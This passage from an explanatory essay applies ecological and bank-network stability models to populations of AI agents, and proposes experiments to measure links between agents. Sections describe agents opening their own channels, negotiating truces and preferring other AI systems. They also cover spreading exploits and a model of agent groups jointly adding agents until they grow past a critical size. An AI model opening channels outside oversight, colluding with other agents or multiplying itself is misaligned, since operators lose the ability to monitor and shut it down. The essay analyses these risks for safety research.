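In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and Robert May, the ecologist behind the original criterion, used ecological models to explain how trouble spreads among banks. They argued that complexity had helped to destabilise the financial system before the crisis that began in 2007. Perhaps two-thirds of the growth in banks' balance sheets over the preceding decades had come from claims within the financial system.

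In a simple model of bank lending, all banks are the same size and each borrows from the same number of others. When one fails, its creditors share the loss. Suppose that loans to other banks make up 30% of each bank's assets, and that a bank can absorb losses of up to 4% of its assets. If a failed bank repays nothing to its five creditors, each of them loses 6% and fails too. With ten creditors, each loses 3% and survives, so extra links make the system safer in this case.

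Haldane and May thought losses through shared markets were almost surely more important. A failing bank sells its assets quickly, which lowers their price for every other bank that holds them. If each failure costs every other bank 1% of its assets, banks that can absorb a 4% loss survive three failures, but five failures bring down all the remaining banks.

They also warned that banks had become too alike. If five banks each hold a single, different kind of asset, and each asset has an independent 1% chance of losing enough value to ruin its bank, the chance that all five banks fail is 1 in 10 billion. If every bank instead spreads its money equally across all five assets, Haldane and May's formula makes total collapse about 26 times as likely, because a loss that ruins one bank ruins them all. But the chance that at least one bank fails drops from about 5% to almost zero. The identical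 banks are therefore more dangerous only if total collapse is much worse than separate failures.

Haldane and May proposed larger reserves for the banks whose failure would do the most damage, central clearing houses to replace complex direct trades, and more variety and modularity among banks.

The physicist Neil Johnson, in *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*, replied that nobody would fly in a paper plane scaled up to the size of a jumbo jet. Small changes to a model's assumptions can turn a stable outcome into an unstable one, and in markets both the participants and their links can change instantly. Johnson wanted rigorous tests against financial data before anyone suggested policies. Haldane and May's models support the point about assumptions, since extra links help when creditors split a loss but offer no such protection when the loss comes through a shared market.

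The economist Thomas Lux defended the comparison in the same issue of *Nature*. Lux argued that similar networks can behave alike whatever their members are, but did not equate banks with predators and prey. Lux also argued that bank regulation had ignored these network effects, and wanted better measurements of how banks are connected.

*Ecology, Economics, and Network Dynamics* (Hastings, Young-Taft and Tsen, 2020) traces the dispute between MacArthur and May to their different assumptions about what happens when links are added. MacArthur divided a fixed flow of energy among its paths, so extra paths made each one weaker, while May kept the strength of the links constant. The paper also warns that links which share out ordinary losses can transmit unusual ones. Forecasters expected US subprime mortgages to cause losses of 2% to 3% of national output. An earlier crisis among US savings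 and loan associations had cost about as much without causing a worldwide recession. Hastings and colleagues argue that the subprime crisis did cause one partly because the financial network had become too connected, though two cases can't establish this.

### Can an economy grow too large?

The closest economic counterpart to May's derivation is a model of supply chains. Moran and Bouchaud (2019), in *May's Instability in Large Economies*, assume that each firm needs fixed amounts of particular inputs and cannot substitute others. In the simplest version, every firm has productivity z and buys from c suppliers, and J measures how much it needs from each. If competition removes all profit and every firm charges the same price p, then

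z·p = J·c·p + V,

where V is the cost of labour. The price is therefore V/(z − Jc). With J = 1, c = 4 and V = 1, the price is 1 when productivity is 5 and 10 when it is 4.1. A further 1% fall in productivity raises the price to about 17, and at a productivity of 4 no price balances the equation.

Beyond May's threshold, a fixed point becomes unstable. Beyond this one, the economy loses its workable equilibrium altogether.

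The total number of firms does not appear in the formula, but Moran and Bouchaud show that adding firms can still bring the economy closer to the threshold. If existing firms trade with a newcomer and their productivity stays the same, the economy can only become more fragile. This result assumes that firms need the newcomer's goods in addition to everything they already buy. Moran and Bouchaud also conjecture that economies move towards the threshold as firms make more complicated products, cut spare suppliers to save money and raise their profit margins.

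The model describes only equilibria, and Moran and Bouchaud say it needs realistic dynamics before anyone can calibrate it. Its result also depends on how easily firms can replace one input with another. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) explains that if they can do so easily enough, a workable equilibrium exists for any network. AI agents that can get the same information from several colleagues would have similar protection.

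*Are large complex economic systems unstable?* (2010) lists two main objections to May's result, that it covers only small disturbances and that it assumes random links. Applying the result to populations of AI agents raises several more.

### Do agent populations have a fixed point?

The comparison with ecosystems is strongest for populations of agents that have an equilibrium, as in the models of false claims. Other populations have none. For example, agents on a software project start with empty files and stop when they finish, and an update to the underlying model may change their behaviour halfway through.

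The eigenvalue test requires a fixed point, so when a population has none, researchers have to compare disturbed runs with undisturbed ones. The lack of a fixed point does not by itself make the population more or less stable. A short project limits how much an error can grow. For example, an error that doubles every day can grow only eightfold in three days.

### Copies that respond alike

The effects of May's independent links mostly cancel out, but copies of one AI model may respond to a message in much the same way, so their effects would add up.

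Suppose each agent has k neighbours, and the effect of each link is the sum of a part common to all links and an independent part. Let σ² be the average squared effect, and r the share of it that comes from the common part. The independent parts produce a disc of eigenvalues with a radius of about σ√k, while the common part shifts one eigenvalue by σk√r. The common part has the larger effect once r exceeds about 1/k, which is 1% for agents with 100 neighbours.

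If agents tend to copy a deviation, the population becomes unstable at a smaller size than May's formula predicts. If they tend to oppose it, the deviation fades sooner, although agents that act in turns may overcorrect. More complicated correlations can change the formula in other ways. *Spectral properties of non-Hermitian real random matrices with long-range correlations* (2026) reports scaling laws that differ from the usual square root.

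Liu's three-agent experiment is weak evidence that a shared model strengthens the links. Without the 1s that Liu put on the diagonal, the spectral radius was about 0.5 when all three agents had neutral instructions and 0.3 when their instructions favoured different strategies. Liu concluded that habits from the shared model mattered more than the agents' instructions, but the earlier comparison with coin flips suggests that much of the influence was random drift.

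### Channels that connect everyone

Each link in May's equations joins two species, whereas a message board, a market price or a shared library connects all the agents that use it, so each new agent can affect all the others. This tends to make the system less stable, as falling asset prices did in Haldane and May's model of banks.

Adding up the effects of separate links is also less reliable when agents share a channel, because the first peer an agent sees may influence it much less or much more than later ones. Such differences appeared in the experiments on false claims and cheating.

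Some shared channels make a population more stable. When too many agents want the same computers, the price rises, which reduces demand from all of them. An operator can also monitor one message board more easily than thousands of private conversations.

### Agents that change their own links

Johnson's objection about changing links applies even more strongly to AI agents, because they can reason about the population they belong to. They have already opened their own channels and negotiated truces. Hammond and colleagues add that AI systems may come to prefer dealing with each other, for instance because other AI systems respond faster, and that some systems could become more central than anyone intended.

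If links change as quickly as behaviour does, the equations have to include both as variables. A population of 100 agents has 100 agent states and 9,900 possible links, so its interaction matrix would need 10,000 rows.

This difference can make the system more or less stable. Agents that stop relying on an unreliable agent limit the damage, much as predators help a rarer prey species recover by switching to another. But they have to notice the fault first, so they may stop a large outbreak without preventing small errors from growing. Agents can also spread a successful exploit further by seeking out others that have it.

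### Copying and shutdown

A new species usually arrives in small numbers and takes time to multiply, but an operator can launch thousands of agents at once, so a population of agents can jump past a critical size without warning.

Crawley and Tanaka illustrate the danger with a group of 16 agents whose joint attempts to add more agents succeed 10% of the time. The group shrinks because 20% of attempts would have to succeed to outpace losses. In the model, each doubling of the group reduces its chance of failure by about 2.4%, from 90% to 88% the first time. A group of the same agents would therefore start to grow at about 463 members, even though a test of 16 would have shown no growth. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI's published multi-agent results on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents, while the company ran about 10,000 on the Navier–Stokes problem. They recommend enlarging populations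 gradually in controlled environments and measuring how their abilities change.

An operator can shut down all the agents on its own computers at once, whereas nobody can remove a harmful species from every forest at once. But the operator may have much less control over agents that run elsewhere.

### Redesign without a long history

Operators can also rebuild the network. Hammond and colleagues suggest forced pauses, returns to earlier strategies, staggered model updates and limits on how many agents interact. A designer could also choose links that satisfy Thorne's conditions for guaranteed recovery.

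Such changes make a population more stable only if the operator wants stability. The firms that Moran and Bouchaud study also redesign their supply chains, but they bring the economy closer to failure by cutting spare suppliers. A company that removes a reviewing agent to save money may likewise bring its system of agents closer to failure.

Haldane and May acknowledged that ecosystems are the "winnowed survivors" of a long evolution, while financial systems are recent and governments have shaped which institutions survive. Most populations of AI agents are even newer, which makes them more likely to be unstable. Companies abandon combinations of agents that perform badly, but a combination that works well on ordinary days and fails once in several years could last a long time. Hastings and colleagues make a similar point about markets, using the example of a 50-year record that contains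 little evidence about a storm that comes once in 500 years.

### How to test the comparison

Johnson's demand for tests also applies to AI agents, which are easier to test than banks because a researcher can run the same population many times and change one thing.

Suppose agents share estimates of a number in rounds. A researcher raises agent j's estimate by a small amount h, lets the others read it, and compares agent i's next estimate with its average in undisturbed runs. The difference divided by h is the link aᵢⱼ. To measure self-regulation, the researcher disturbs an agent that receives no messages and records the share d of the disturbance that disappears in one round.

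Parts of this method already exist. *ValueFlow* (2026) altered the values expressed in the responses that an agent read and measured how far the agent's own answers shifted. The relationship was roughly linear, and its slope gives the agent's sensitivity. *IF-MAP* (2026) rewrites one agent's prompt in up to ten ways, keeps everything else fixed and measures the effect on the whole system's performance. This gives the agent's total influence but not the strength of each of its links. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) counts a disturbance as amplified by interaction if the collective response is larger than the local one on the same scale.

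Random variation can make a population look less stable than it is. Suppose that every agent reads every other, d is 0.5 and the true σ is 0.05, so the limit is 100 agents. Each agent's estimate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. If h is 1 and the researcher averages ten disturbed and ten undisturbed runs, noise adds 0.008 to the true variance of 0.0025, and the limit appears to be 24 agents. The researcher can correct this by estimating the noise from repeated undisturbed runs and subtracting it.

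The researcher does not need every link to make a prediction. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) gives separate stability limits based on the average link and on the variance of the links. If the average link in the example is 0.01, each round multiplies a shared rise among S agents by

1 − d + 0.01(S − 1).

A group of 11 agents should keep 60% of a shared disturbance after one round, a group of 21 should keep 70%, and a group of 41 should keep 90%. The disturbance should stop fading at 51 agents, well below the limit of 100 agents set by the variance. With 81 agents, it should grow by 30% per round at first.

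A researcher could measure the three smaller groups and publish the predicted limit of 51 agents before running the group of 81. The model, the task and the way agents communicate would have to stay the same. If the 81 agents still recovered, the links between them might have weakened as the group grew, or the equations might leave out something important.

Predictions far beyond the tested sizes would be much less certain. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, the parameter for the benefit of collaboration is 0.035, which gives a critical size of 463. At 0.04 the critical size would be 304, and at 0.03 it would be 811.

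The method also requires agents to respond gradually. The agents in Qian's preregistered economy experiment instead ignored small pushes and then jumped to a different state. With agents like these, links measured with small pushes will be close to zero, and the population will look safer than it is. Researchers should repeat the measurements with pushes of several sizes and check that the responses grow in proportion.
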